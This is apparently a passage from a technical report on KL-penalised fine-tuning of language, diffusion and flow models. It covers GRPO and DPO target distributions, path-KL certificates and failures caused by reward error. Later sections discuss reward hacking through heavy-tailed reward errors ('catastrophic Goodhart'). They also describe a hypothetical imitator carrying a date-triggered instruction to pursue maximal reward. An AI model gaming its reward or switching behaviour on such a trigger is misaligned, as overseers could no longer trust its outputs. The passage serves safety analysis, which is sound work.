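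Test scores and stability do not show how close a model is to p*. Tang and Munos measured that distance in their 100-output problem, where neither K1 nor K3 in the loss brought the model closer to p*. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL. They suggest that the model had moved too little for the order of the KL's arguments to matter. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models start much further apart, and K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended KL, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

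### The distribution GRPO aims at

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) became widely known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. The standard version puts the K3 estimate in the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still does so. It recommends putting K1 in the reward and recording which estimate each run used and where.

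The swapped divergence changes the target even before GRPO rescales the rewards. Maximising E_p[r] - beta KL(p_base || p) over all distributions requires r(y) + beta p_base(y)/p(y) to equal the same constant, lambda, for every output. Solving for p gives

p(y) = beta p_base(y) / (lambda - r(y)),

where lambda makes the probabilities sum to one. In Tang and Munos's experiment, training with K3 in the loss converged to this distribution. For the three-output example at beta = 1, lambda is 2.021.

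| | Base model | Tilted distribution | Optimum with KL arguments swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.900 | 0.739 | 0.445 |
| Output B | 0.090 | 0.201 | 0.088 |
| Output C | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.467 |
| J | 0.110 | 0.198 | -0.457 |

With the same rewards and the same beta, C is almost eight times as likely as it is under the tilted distribution. The result is worse than the untrained base model on the intended objective J. A developer who assumed the run had approached p* would be wrong, however well the optimiser had worked.

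The division by the standard deviation changes the target again. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse GRPO's stationary distributions, those at which its updates would leave the model unchanged on average. They treat each answer as a single choice and ignore a safeguard that limits the size of each update. For every answer the model can produce,

p(y) = p_base(y) / (1 - A(y)/beta),

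where A(y) is the answer's expected advantage. With two possible answers and large groups, let q be the probability of the answer with the higher reward. Its advantage is sqrt((1 - q)/q), because the difference between the two rewards cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The denominator in the formula must be positive, so the advantage must be less than beta, and this gives q > 1/(1 + beta²).

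At beta = 0.04, the stationary GRPO distribution must give the higher-reward answer a probability above 99.8%, however rare it was under the base model and however small the difference in reward. Suppose a bad answer has a base probability of one in a million and a reward 0.1 above the alternative. The tilted distribution would produce it about 12 times in a million, while the stationary GRPO distribution would produce it almost every time. In practice, training might never sample such a rare answer and so never reach that distribution, but if training does sample it, its low base probability won't keep it rare.

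Vojnovic and Yun also show how to make the target an exponential tilt of the base model by the reward again. The developer multiplies K3 by the ratio of the sample's probability under the new model to its probability under the model that produced it, which corrects the penalty's gradient, and stops dividing by the standard deviation.

For full-length texts, even the swapped-KL target is unproved. Standard code applies K3 to each token, given the earlier tokens that the current model generated. According to Tang and Munos, the resulting gradient does not match that of any known divergence between distributions over whole texts.

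Other recipes have no penalty. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, a 2025 recipe whose developers argue that dropping the penalty lets the model explore more and saves memory. Shah and colleagues also note that the training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss. Without a penalty, any distribution over the highest-reward outputs is optimal. If a program gives reward 1 to every correct answer, a model that uses a thousand different correct solutions scores the same as a model that repeats one. Which model training produces depends on the starting point, the random samples and the optimiser. Training with K1 in the loss has the same unpenalised objective on average, even if the configuration file lists a large beta.

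### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on pairs of responses in which a person or a model has marked one as better. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The method assumes that the probability of preferring y1 to y2 is 1/(1 + exp(-(r(y1) - r(y2)))), known as the Bradley–Terry model. The formula for p* then gives

r(y1) - r(y2) = beta [log(p*(y1)/p_base(y1)) - log(p*(y2)/p_base(y2))].

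The unknown Z has cancelled. DPO puts the network's probabilities in place of p* and adjusts them until the predicted preferences fit the data.

The loss depends only on differences between log likelihood ratios for responses in the data. In the three-output example with beta = 1, suppose the data include comparisons of A with B but never include C. A perfect fit requires B to be 0.272 times as likely as A. This holds both for the tilted distribution, where C has probability 0.061, and for a model that produces C 90% of the time, so the two have the same loss. The second model is 3.8 nats from the base.

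More comparisons between A and B would not settle the matter. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that even with unlimited data, the DPO loss leaves the model's behaviour arbitrary on responses the data do not cover. Song and colleagues prove that if the base model gives some response zero probability, a DPO model can fit the rewards well on the base model's outputs and still have infinite KL from the base. The KL penalty in the derivation of DPO therefore does not guarantee that the trained model has finite KL from the base.

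Song and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the shortfall in J. If no model that training can reach makes any response more than C times as likely as the base does, the shortfall is at most proportional to C times the square root of the error in the learned rewards. Under this condition, DPO approaches p* as the error goes to zero. For text, C can be extremely large. The 24-token task of Ziegler and colleagues has about 10^113 possible outputs, so at least one must have a base probability no higher than about 10^-113. If the network could learn to produce that output every time, C would be at least about 10^113.

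In practice, a network's behaviour on one response carries over to similar ones, so the outcome is less arbitrary than the theorem allows. The measured KL divergences are still large. Song and colleagues trained models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens and compared DPO with a variant that adds a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples. The variant reduced the KL from 44.9 to 27.1 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 nats for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Even 27.1 nats is too large to limit the rate of a one-in-a-million event.

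### KL on training prompts and on other prompts

A correctly computed KL still applies only to the prompts and settings on which the developer computed it. Because KL is never negative, if no prompt is more than K times as common in deployment as in the measured distribution, the average KL in deployment is at most K times the measured average. If deployment includes prompts that the measured distribution never contains, no finite K exists.

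Latif and colleagues used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. Every training prompt included a guardrail, a system prompt that told the model to assess the request and refuse harmful ones. They tested the model without the guardrail because users of an open model may not include it. The KL penalty (beta = 0.04) applied only to prompts with the guardrail, so they conclude that a small KL in training does not limit the change in the unsafe rate in chats without the guardrail.

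For a small change u in the weights, the average KL on the training prompts is approximately ½ u^T F u. The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the model's probabilities on those prompts are to each direction of change. If a direction barely affects the training prompts, the weights can move a long way along it with almost no increase in KL, and the effect on other prompts may be large.

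The average K3 in the training log stayed below about 0.0019 per token, but responses averaged roughly 750 to 800 tokens, so the total could reach about 1.5 nats per response. Even if that total were valid for plain chat, the binary KL bound would allow the unsafe rate to rise from the original model's 15.4% to about 93%. The logged K3 is also not an unbiased estimate of KL, because the sampler used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, while the code calculated K3 from the model's unmodified probabilities.

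In the tests without the guardrail, the unsafe rate was 15.2%, not detectably different from the original's. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93% to 88%, which is at the edge of statistical significance, and the model gave no final answer on 49 problems, compared with at most 26 for the original. Latif and colleagues did not report the KL in plain chat, so their experiment does not show how much larger it was there. Schwarzer and Niekum did find such a gap in their Qwen3 models, which stayed close to the originals in the default mode but not with reasoning disabled.

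A limit on the weights themselves would apply to every prompt. Latif and colleagues' own method, which pulls the weights back toward their starting values after each update, lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9%. Deriving a guarantee from it would require knowing how fast the unsafe rate can change as the weights move, which they did not estimate. They note that a bound derived this way would limit improvement as much as deterioration, and they do not regard it as a safety certificate.

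## Why fine-tuned diffusion and flow models miss their target distribution

Likelihoods are hard to compute for diffusion and flow models, so fine-tuning methods usually penalise changes to the sampling process rather than to the output distribution. This penalty can be used to certify how far the outputs have moved from the base model's. But it also changes the optimum, so even a perfectly trained model usually misses the tilted distribution unless its sampler adds noise in a particular way.

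### The cost of steering the sampler

Let X_t be the unfinished sample at time t, from pure noise at t = 0 to the finished output at t = 1. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise along the way. In a step of length h, it moves X_t to

X_t + h b(X_t, t) + sqrt(h) sigma(t) e,

where the drift b comes from the base network, e is standard normal noise, and the noise schedule sigma(t) sets the amount of randomness at each time. Fine-tuning changes the network and therefore the drift. Write this change as sigma(t) u(X_t, t), where u is the control, a term from the theory of steering random systems. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, treat fine-tuning as the search for a control that maximises

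E[r(X_1)] - beta E[sum of h |u|²/2].

The expected penalty in this objective is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole sampling paths. Given the current state, the next state is normal under both models, with the same variance, h sigma², and means that differ by h sigma u. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance, which is h |u|²/2. Both models draw their starting noise from the same distribution, so the KL divergence over the whole path is the expected sum of these per-step terms.

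In the limit of infinitely small steps, the sum becomes an integral. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) proves the integral version under conditions that limit the control's growth. For a sampler with finitely many steps, the calculation above is enough.

The output is the last point of the path, so the data processing inequality gives

KL(outputs) ≤ KL(paths).

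### Using the path KL as a certificate

An auditor can estimate the path KL by running the fine-tuned sampler, evaluating both networks at every state it visits, and summing h |u|²/2. The average over many runs estimates an upper bound on the outputs' KL divergence from the base model. This calculation doesn't require the likelihood of a finished image, the reward or a normalising constant.

The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose each run gives a KL estimate between 0 and 4 nats. With 10,000 independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives 95% confidence that the true path KL is at most 0.05 nats above the sample average. If the estimate from a single run has no upper limit, a few very rare paths could account for most of the KL, and the auditor might never see one.

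An operator can create such a limit by capping the length of u at U during generation. The path KL is then at most U²/2 on every prompt, and no sampling is needed to establish this. The cap also limits chi-squared divergence. Under the base model, the squared likelihood ratio averages exp(h |u|²) at each step and at most exp(U²) over the whole path, so the chi-squared divergence is at most exp(U²) - 1. With U = 0.2, the KL limit is 0.02 nats and the chi-squared limit is 0.041. If an output has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, the chi-squared limit keeps its probability after fine-tuning below about 0.02%, while the KL limit alone would allow about 0.3%.

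The certificate covers only the stochastic sampler used in the measurement, and it compares the fine-tuned model with the base model under that same sampler. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that flow models typically generate samples deterministically, without adding fresh noise. The path KL is useless for a deterministic sampler because it depends on the control, which is the change in drift divided by sigma. As sigma goes to zero, any fixed nonzero change in velocity makes the path KL go to infinity.

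A path KL computed for a stochastic sampler does not carry over to deterministic generation. The two samplers produce the same distribution of outputs only if the network's velocities are exactly right for the distribution it generates, which may not be true of a partly trained network.

### The factor left by the starting noise

The identity for J from the start of the report applies to distributions over paths as well as over outputs. For a fixed starting noise x_0, the best distribution over paths is the base model's, reweighted by exp(r(X_1)/beta) and divided by a normalising constant Z(x_0). This constant is the base model's average of exp(r(X_1)/beta) over paths that start at x_0, so it depends on x_0.

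Some starting points lead to high rewards much more often than others. The tilted distribution would use these more often, but the sampler always draws x_0 from the same normal distribution, and the control acts only afterwards. Averaging over starting points gives the output distribution at the optimum:

p(y) = p_base(y) exp(r(y)/beta) × E_base[1/Z(X_0) | X_1 = y].

The last factor should be constant, but it generally depends on y. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. The bias is most severe when sampling adds no fresh noise, so that x_0 determines the output. Z(x_0) then equals exp(r(y)/beta), the last factor cancels the reward factor, and the optimum is the unmodified base model.

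A one-dimensional example shows how the bias depends on the sampler. The base distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is -(x - 3)², and beta is 1. The tilted density is proportional to exp(-x²/2 - (x - 3)²), so it is normal with mean 2 and variance 1/3.

Let psi be the squared correlation between the base sampler's starting noise and its output. Given x_0, the base output is normal with mean sqrt(psi) x_0 and variance 1 - psi. Multiplying its density by exp(-(x - 3)²) and rescaling gives another normal distribution, with mean (sqrt(psi) x_0 + 6(1 - psi))/(3 - 2 psi) and variance (1 - psi)/(3 - 2 psi). Averaging over x_0 leaves a normal distribution with

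mean = 6(1 - psi)/(3 - 2 psi) and variance = (1 + 2(1 - psi)²)/(3 - 2 psi)².

This is a special case of a formula that *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) derives for normal base distributions and quadratic rewards. If sigma is constant and the flow moves along straight lines between noise and data, the paper's expression for psi reduces to exp(-pi sigma²/2).

| Sampler noise | psi | Mean | Variance | KL from the tilted distribution | KL of outputs from the base | Path KL from the base |
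|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output independent of the start | 0 | 2.00 | 0.333 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Constant, sigma = 1 | 0.208 | 1.84 | 0.338 | 0.04 | 1.90 | 2.35 |
| Constant, sigma = 0.5 | 0.675 | 1.18 | 0.445 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 2.36 |
| None (limit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.45 | 0 | 0 |

Every row shows the model at a perfect optimum. Even so, at sigma = 0.5 the model's mean has moved only a little more than halfway to the target mean. The path KL is still a valid upper bound on the outputs' KL there, but it is almost three times as large. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that in this setting, whenever psi is above zero, the mean falls short of the target and the variance is too large.

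### The memoryless schedule and Adjoint Matching

If the base sampler's output is independent of its starting noise, Z(x_0) is the same for every x_0, and the optimum is the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. For a straight-line flow, their memoryless noise schedule is

sigma(t)² = 2(1 - t)/t.

The noise the sampler adds is infinite at the start, which removes all dependence on x_0, and falls to zero as the image is finished. Beyler and Bach (2026) point out in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* that this sampler exactly reverses the process that adds noise to data until only noise is left. The final noise in that process is independent of the data, so the image the sampler generates is independent of the noise x_0 it starts from.

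Other schedules can be memoryless too, but after training with this one, a developer can switch to any other schedule, including deterministic sampling, and still generate from the tilted distribution. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a model trained with a schedule that is not memoryless has to use the same schedule at generation.

Adjoint Matching is an algorithm for finding the optimal control. It samples paths from the current model with the memoryless schedule and computes the gradient of the reward at each finished output. It then carries this gradient backwards through the base model's drift to estimate how a small change to the sample at each earlier time would have affected the reward, and fits the control to these estimates by least squares. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the expected loss has only one critical point, the optimal control.

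Their theorem applies to an unrestricted control function and exact averages, and their derivations assume a perfectly trained base model. A real network stops short of the optimum and, as with language models, the gap can't be measured because Z is unknown.

The training loss does not measure how far the fine-tuned model is from its target distribution. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) splits the Adjoint Matching loss into a variance term and a bias term. The bias term equals the KL divergence from the optimal path distribution to the learned one when the paths come from the optimal process, but during training they come from the current model.

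### Clipping or abandoning the schedule

The memoryless schedule requires infinite noise at t = 0, which no computer can simulate, and Dandapanthula and Boffi note that it is numerically unstable near that point. One remedy is to clip the schedule. In the one-dimensional example, holding sigma constant at its memoryless value for t = 0.2 over the first fifth of the process gives a psi of 0.008 and an optimal mean of 1.994, so the clipping does almost no harm.

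Clipping has a larger effect on features that vary more. If the base distribution has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the same clipping leaves psi at 0.33. In images, coarse features such as the overall layout vary the most, and a diffusion model determines these first. Clipping the early noise therefore mainly affects coarse features, and a developer who clips should check them for bias.

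Other methods abandon the schedule. In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use a deterministic sampler to avoid the extreme early noise. They state that their method does not generate exactly the tilted distribution, but it trains faster and allows penalties other than the squared control. Computing the control for only the last sampling step, instead of all 20, also reduced the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds on FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter image model.

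Even the paper's best configuration lost most of the base model's variety, as measured by recall, which is roughly the share of base-model images that have a close match among the fine-tuned model's images. Its recall was 13%, compared with 1% for DRaFT, an older method that differentiates the reward through the end of the sampling process.

With deterministic sampling, the penalty is no longer a KL divergence, and it can be smaller than the KL divergence of the outputs from the base. In the one-dimensional example, with a penalty of half the squared change in velocity, the optimal path from x_0 ends at (x_0 + 3 pi)/(1 + pi). The outputs therefore have mean 2.28, which is too high, and variance 0.058, about a sixth of the target's. The average penalty is 1.83, but the KL divergence of the outputs from the base is 3.54 nats, so an auditor cannot report the penalty as an upper bound.

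Some methods still target the tilted distribution without using the memoryless schedule. Tang's analysis allows the distribution of the starting noise to change along with the control. The optimal starting distribution is the original one multiplied by Z(x_0) and rescaled, which cancels the unwanted factor. The path KL then includes the KL between the two starting distributions, and the developer needs a second model to sample from the new one. *Efficient Generative Modeling beyond Memoryless Diffusion via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) describes a related remedy that trains a separate corrector for the bias.

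Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, avoid the control problem by increasing the strength of the tilt in small stages and fitting a new velocity field at each one. In theory the final field generates the tilted distribution exactly, but they point out that in practice each fit is incomplete and the errors can accumulate over the stages. One version of the method also has an error from the size of the stages.

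### When the target itself is the problem

Developers sometimes miss the tilted distribution deliberately, because tilting can change the proportions of different kinds of sample. Beyler and Bach consider a base distribution with two equally common clusters whose centres have the same reward. If the reward penalises spread in one direction, the tilted distribution favours the cluster that is tighter in that direction, however far apart the two are. For example, if the clusters have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 in that direction and the reward is minus half the squared distance from the centre line, beta = 1 turns a 50:50 split into 67:33. A reward for brighter handwritten digits could make the model draw more eights, if eights are brighter on average.

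They address this by penalizing the control more heavily early in the process, while the model is still settling coarse features such as which digit to draw. They prove that this amounts to adding KL penalties on the early parts of the path. On mixtures of normal distributions and on handwritten digits, the method gave a better trade-off between reward and balance than Adjoint Matching. The method's optimum is generally not the tilted distribution, so a developer should not certify it as such. The unweighted path KL of the resulting model is still an upper bound on its distance from the base.

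### Steering at generation with a few samples

Reward guidance leaves the weights unchanged and adds the control during generation. The exact control depends on the average of exp(r(X_1)/beta) over all the ways the base model could finish the current partial sample. Practical systems estimate this average from k possible endings, called particles, and k is often small. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the estimate causes two kinds of error, even with a memoryless schedule.

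The first problem is overshooting. With one particle, the control follows the average gradient of the reward over possible final outputs, which can make it too strong. For a normal base distribution and a quadratic reward, the exact control is weaker by a factor of 1 + 2v/beta, where v is the remaining variance in the final output. In the one-dimensional example, one-particle guidance produces outputs with mean 3.23, past the reward's peak at 3, and variance 0.135. The tilted distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.333.

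Adding particles reduces the error slowly, because the distance between the outputs of k-particle and one-particle guidance grows at most in proportion to sqrt(log k). Correcting a large error can therefore take exponentially many particles. Dividing the reward by the missing factor at each step removes the error completely for a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, without extra particles. On FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image model, ordinary guidance towards brightness in one corner removed a welder from the picture, while corrected guidance kept him.

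The second error is getting the proportions of distant clusters wrong. Suppose the base model produces two clusters equally often, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 for positive outputs and -2 for negative ones. At beta = 1, the tilted distribution puts 88% of outputs on the positive side. Guidance with any finite number of particles leaves the split at 50:50, because the reward's gradient is zero on both sides.

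Applying best-of-n sampling to the guided sampler raises the fraction of samples on the positive side to 1 - 2^(-n). This is 87.5% for n = 3, close to the target, but 99.9% for n = 10. The right n depends on the reward and beta, so best-of-n does not reach the tilted distribution in general.

When the schedule is not memoryless, the initial value function bias reduces the overshoot by moving the mean back and widening the distribution. Because the two errors can partly cancel, the average reward can be close to the target's even when the whole distribution is not.

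### Penalising the outputs directly

The path KL can be large even when the output distribution has not changed. For example, if a flow produces a round cloud of points, adding a rotation about the cloud's centre changes every path, and the velocity almost everywhere, but leaves the cloud the same. Passaro and colleagues set out to fix this weakness of the usual velocity penalty.

Common implementations compute something other than the path KL. For a straight-line flow with the memoryless schedule, the path KL weights the squared velocity difference at time t by t/(1 - t), so changes near the end count most. Training code often uses equal or heuristic weights instead, so the result is not in nats. Many fast methods also evaluate the difference on noised final images rather than on the states the sampler visits. The noised images and the sampler's states have the same distribution at the exact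 memoryless optimum, but may not during training.

Those methods also replace the log likelihood of an image with the negative flow-matching loss on that image, which, with suitable weights, is a lower bound on the log likelihood up to an additive constant. The gap between the bound and the true value can differ between images and change during training, so a likelihood ratio computed from two such values can be too high or too low and does not give an upper bound on KL divergence.

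Passaro and colleagues add a second penalty, Distributional Functional Rewards, that acts on the outputs. They choose a measure of how a distribution differs from the base model's, calculate how that measure would change if an image became slightly more likely, and use the result as an additional reward for that image. One version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average distances between samples. An image's reward is then its average distance from the current model's other images minus its average distance from the base model's images, which discourages both repetition and drift from the base model.

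The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, fine-tuned on two tasks: arranging objects as a prompt describes and rendering requested text. Models were compared at equal task scores. The baseline, RAM, uses only a velocity penalty. Drift is the Fréchet distance between the fine-tuned model's images and the base model's, computed from the means and covariances of image features. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between images generated from the same prompt.

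| | Drift, objects | Diversity, objects | Drift, text | Diversity, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 0.302 | | 0.258 |
| RAM, velocity penalty only | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| With MMD reward | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet reward | 112 | 0.193 | 121 | 0.213 |
| With perceptual diversity reward | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

For each task, the RAM row shows the strongest velocity penalty at which all three training runs reached a score of 0.96. The largest gain in diversity was 29%, on the object task, but that model was still a quarter less diverse than the base model. The last two versions were trained on measures closely related to those in the table, so the MMD row is the fairest test of the method.

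These figures are evidence that the extra reward helps, but they do not certify the outputs. The Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of the features. Each comparison used 64 images per model and prompt, and two sets of that size would differ even if they came from the same model.

MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but it is insensitive to rare outputs. If a model replaces 0.1% of its draws from the base distribution with one forbidden image, the squared MMD is a millionth of what it would be if the model always produced that image. The method also changes the target to a tilt by the combined reward. Passaro and colleagues note that their description of this target assumes exact optimisation, which training only approximates.

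### Changing only the starting noise

With a deterministic generator, a developer can freeze the network and change only the distribution of its starting noise, which is the one thing the control discussed earlier could not change. Let g(z) be the output from noise z. If the developer reweights the noise distribution by exp(r(g(z))/beta), the probability of any set of outputs E is the integral of that weight under the base noise distribution, over the noises that lead to E, divided by the normalizing constant Z. Shin and colleagues prove that this is exactly the probability of E under the tilted distribution.

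The output is a function of the noise, so the data processing inequality applies again:

KL(outputs) ≤ KL(starting noise).

This bound holds for the deterministic sampler used in practice and requires no image likelihoods. Bounding the KL of the learned noise distribution remains difficult. Shin and colleagues train a second flow to produce the noise, but they estimate its likelihood with a heuristic surrogate and replace the KL penalty with a squared velocity difference. Their training loss is therefore not a certificate, even though the tilted distribution is the optimum of the exact objective.

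Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, use a simpler correction that does have a provable bound. For starting noise z, a network proposes a shift m(z). The sampler adds this shift and a random normal perturbation with standard deviation s to z, then rescales the result to the original length of z. They prove that

KL(starting noise) ≤ E[|m(z)|²] / (2s²),

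where the average is over ordinary normal noise. If the shift is zero, the random perturbation and rescaling leave the normal distribution unchanged, because it looks the same in every direction. The corrected and original noise are therefore the same function of two pairs: z with a shifted perturbation, and z with an unshifted one. The KL between the pairs is the right-hand side, and applying the function cannot increase it.

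An auditor can estimate this bound by drawing normal noise and running the correction network, without generating any images. If the operator caps the length of m(z), the bound holds on every prompt without sampling. If the operator removes the random perturbation at generation to make the correction deterministic, s is zero and the bound becomes infinite.

The bound permits only small shifts. Suppose a noise vector has 16,384 numbers and a length of about 128, and s = 0.1. To guarantee a KL of at most 1 nat, the shift must have a root-mean-square length of at most 0.14, about a thousandth of the length of the noise. The random perturbation is about ninety times as long as this maximum shift. A larger s allows a larger shift for the same KL but makes the corrected noise more random, so the network has less control over which image results.

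## When the reward or the reference model is wrong

Even if training reaches its optimum exactly and an auditor proves that the fine-tuned model is close to the base model, the reward or the base model may still be wrong. If the reward is too high for some outputs, training can increase it without making the outputs better. Closeness to the base model is reassuring only if the base model behaves acceptably, including in situations its training data never covered.

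### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The reward is r = v + e, where v is the output's true value to the developer and e is the error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of a KL penalty depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare among the base model's outputs. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light otherwise.

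For example, let the probability of an error above t be t^-2 for t of at least 1, and let error and true value be independent. An error above one million then occurs once in a trillion draws. Suppose fine-tuning raises the total probability of those outputs to 1% and scales down all the others equally. The KL divergence from the base model is

0.01 log(0.01 / 10^-12) + 0.99 log 0.99 = 0.230 - 0.010 = 0.22 nats.

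Since 1% of outputs now have an error above one million, the average reward rises by at least 10,000. The average true value stays the same, because the change depends only on the error.

The same gain requires even less KL divergence when the outputs are rarer. If the model instead gives a probability of one in 100,000 to outputs with errors above one billion, the average reward again rises by at least 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. In general, moving a probability of c/t to outputs with errors above t raises the average reward by about c or more and the KL divergence by about (c/t) log(ct) nats, which goes to zero as t grows.

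Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the base model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily small. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result also holds for language models, since next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts.

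Independence is not essential here. If the true value has a light tail, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the base model's. For example, if the true value is sub-Gaussian with sigma = 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change the average by at most about 0.024. The KL certificate is therefore still correct, and it shows that average quality has hardly changed. But the developer can't infer from the higher reward that the model has improved.

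Heavy tails also remove the optimum that the earlier formulas describe. The normalising constant Z is infinite at every beta, so no tilted distribution exists and J has no maximum. The details of training then determine which high-reward model it produces. Kwa and colleagues expect the reward and the KL divergence would usually both grow, instead of the KL divergence shrinking to zero.

Keeping only outputs whose reward exceeds a high threshold can fail in the same way. If the reward's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, a very high reward almost always comes from a very large error. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches the base model's average.

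Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, moving 1% of the probability can add at most 0.1 to the average. But clipping can introduce its own error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the lower limit.

### Light tails and what experimenters have measured

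The error does much less harm when it has light tails and is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value then grows without limit as beta falls, provided the true value has no upper limit. This happens because the weight in the tilted distribution factors as exp(r/beta) = exp(v/beta) × exp(e/beta), so training reweights true value and error separately, and the true value ends up distributed as if the reward had no error. For example, if both are normal, with standard deviations of 1 for the true value and 2 for the error, training at beta = 1 raises the average reward by 5, of which 1 is true value and 4 is error.

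The independence condition is hard to relax. In an example adapted from theirs, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between -1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The average error is zero at every true value, so the reward is unbiased. Yet at beta = 0.5 the average true value rises to only 0.49, compared with 2 under independence. As beta falls further, it approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because the highest rewards come mostly from outputs with variable errors, whose true values are never above 1.

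Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why, in earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, continued optimisation against a reward model eventually made the outputs worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the practical success of reward fine-tuning.

To see which kind of tail rewards have in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal. Its rewards on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026, so this was not an efficient way to exploit the reward model.

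*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that common open-source reward models often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. Its experiments added artificial heavy-tailed signals to test a remedy.

These measurements are encouraging, but they concern rewards, not errors. Kwa and colleagues note that a light-tailed reward could in principle be the sum of a heavy-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error that cancel, though they consider this unlikely. Sample size is a more serious limitation. A sample of 16,000 texts can easily miss a type of output that appears once in 10,000 draws, and the calculation above relied on outputs that appear once in a trillion. To certify that a small KL divergence keeps the reward a reliable measure of true value, a developer would need a limit on the error's tail that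 covers outputs far too rare to sample, and nobody has such a limit for a learned reward model.

### A base model that only imitates

Even with a perfect measure of distance, a certificate relative to the base model may not hold relative to the people or systems it learned to imitate. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that imitates a trusted source, such as human demonstrators who would never take a certain harmful action. Imitation training reduces KL(trusted || base), which mainly penalises the base model for missing things the source does and hardly penalises it for occasionally doing something the source never does.

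KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with biased coins. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads, while the base and fine-tuned coins both land heads with probability 0.005. The trusted coin is then 0.005 nats from the base coin and the fine-tuned coin is zero nats from it, but the fine-tuned coin is infinitely far from the trusted one.

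Fine-tuning can also amplify a small difference between the base model and what it imitates. A base model that takes a harmful action once in a million draws can be within 0.000001 nats of a perfect imitation. By the binary KL bound, a model fine-tuned to within 1 nat of that base model could take the action in up to 9.5% of draws.

Likelihood-ratio caps can be chained. If no output is more than M times as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the base, and none is more than N times as likely under the base as under the trusted source, then none is more than MN times as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the source. But ordinary imitation training does not establish any finite N.

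### Why a better imitator may not help

Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem would persist even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computer program that could predict the demonstrators' actions. Each program's initial weight halves with every additional bit of length, and the imitator then updates the weights on the data.

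Suppose a program imitates the demonstrators well, and we add an instruction to pursue near-maximal reward once some event E occurs. If all the demonstrations date from before 2027, for example, E could be the first appearance of a later date. The original and modified programs make identical predictions on all the data, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. If the added instruction takes K bits, the modified program keeps at least 2^-K times the weight of the original.

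The same modification works for every program, so the modified programs together have a weight of at least 2^-K, and they all pursue near-maximal reward once E occurs. If a mixture includes a distribution with weight w, it gives every output at least w times the probability that the distribution gives it. The distribution's KL divergence from the mixture is then at most log(1/w), which here is 0.69K nats.

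This limit applies to the total over everything the agent does afterwards. If K were 100, the total would be at most 69 nats, which averages less than 0.0001 nats per action over a million actions. A small average per action or per token therefore does not rule out a complete change of behaviour.

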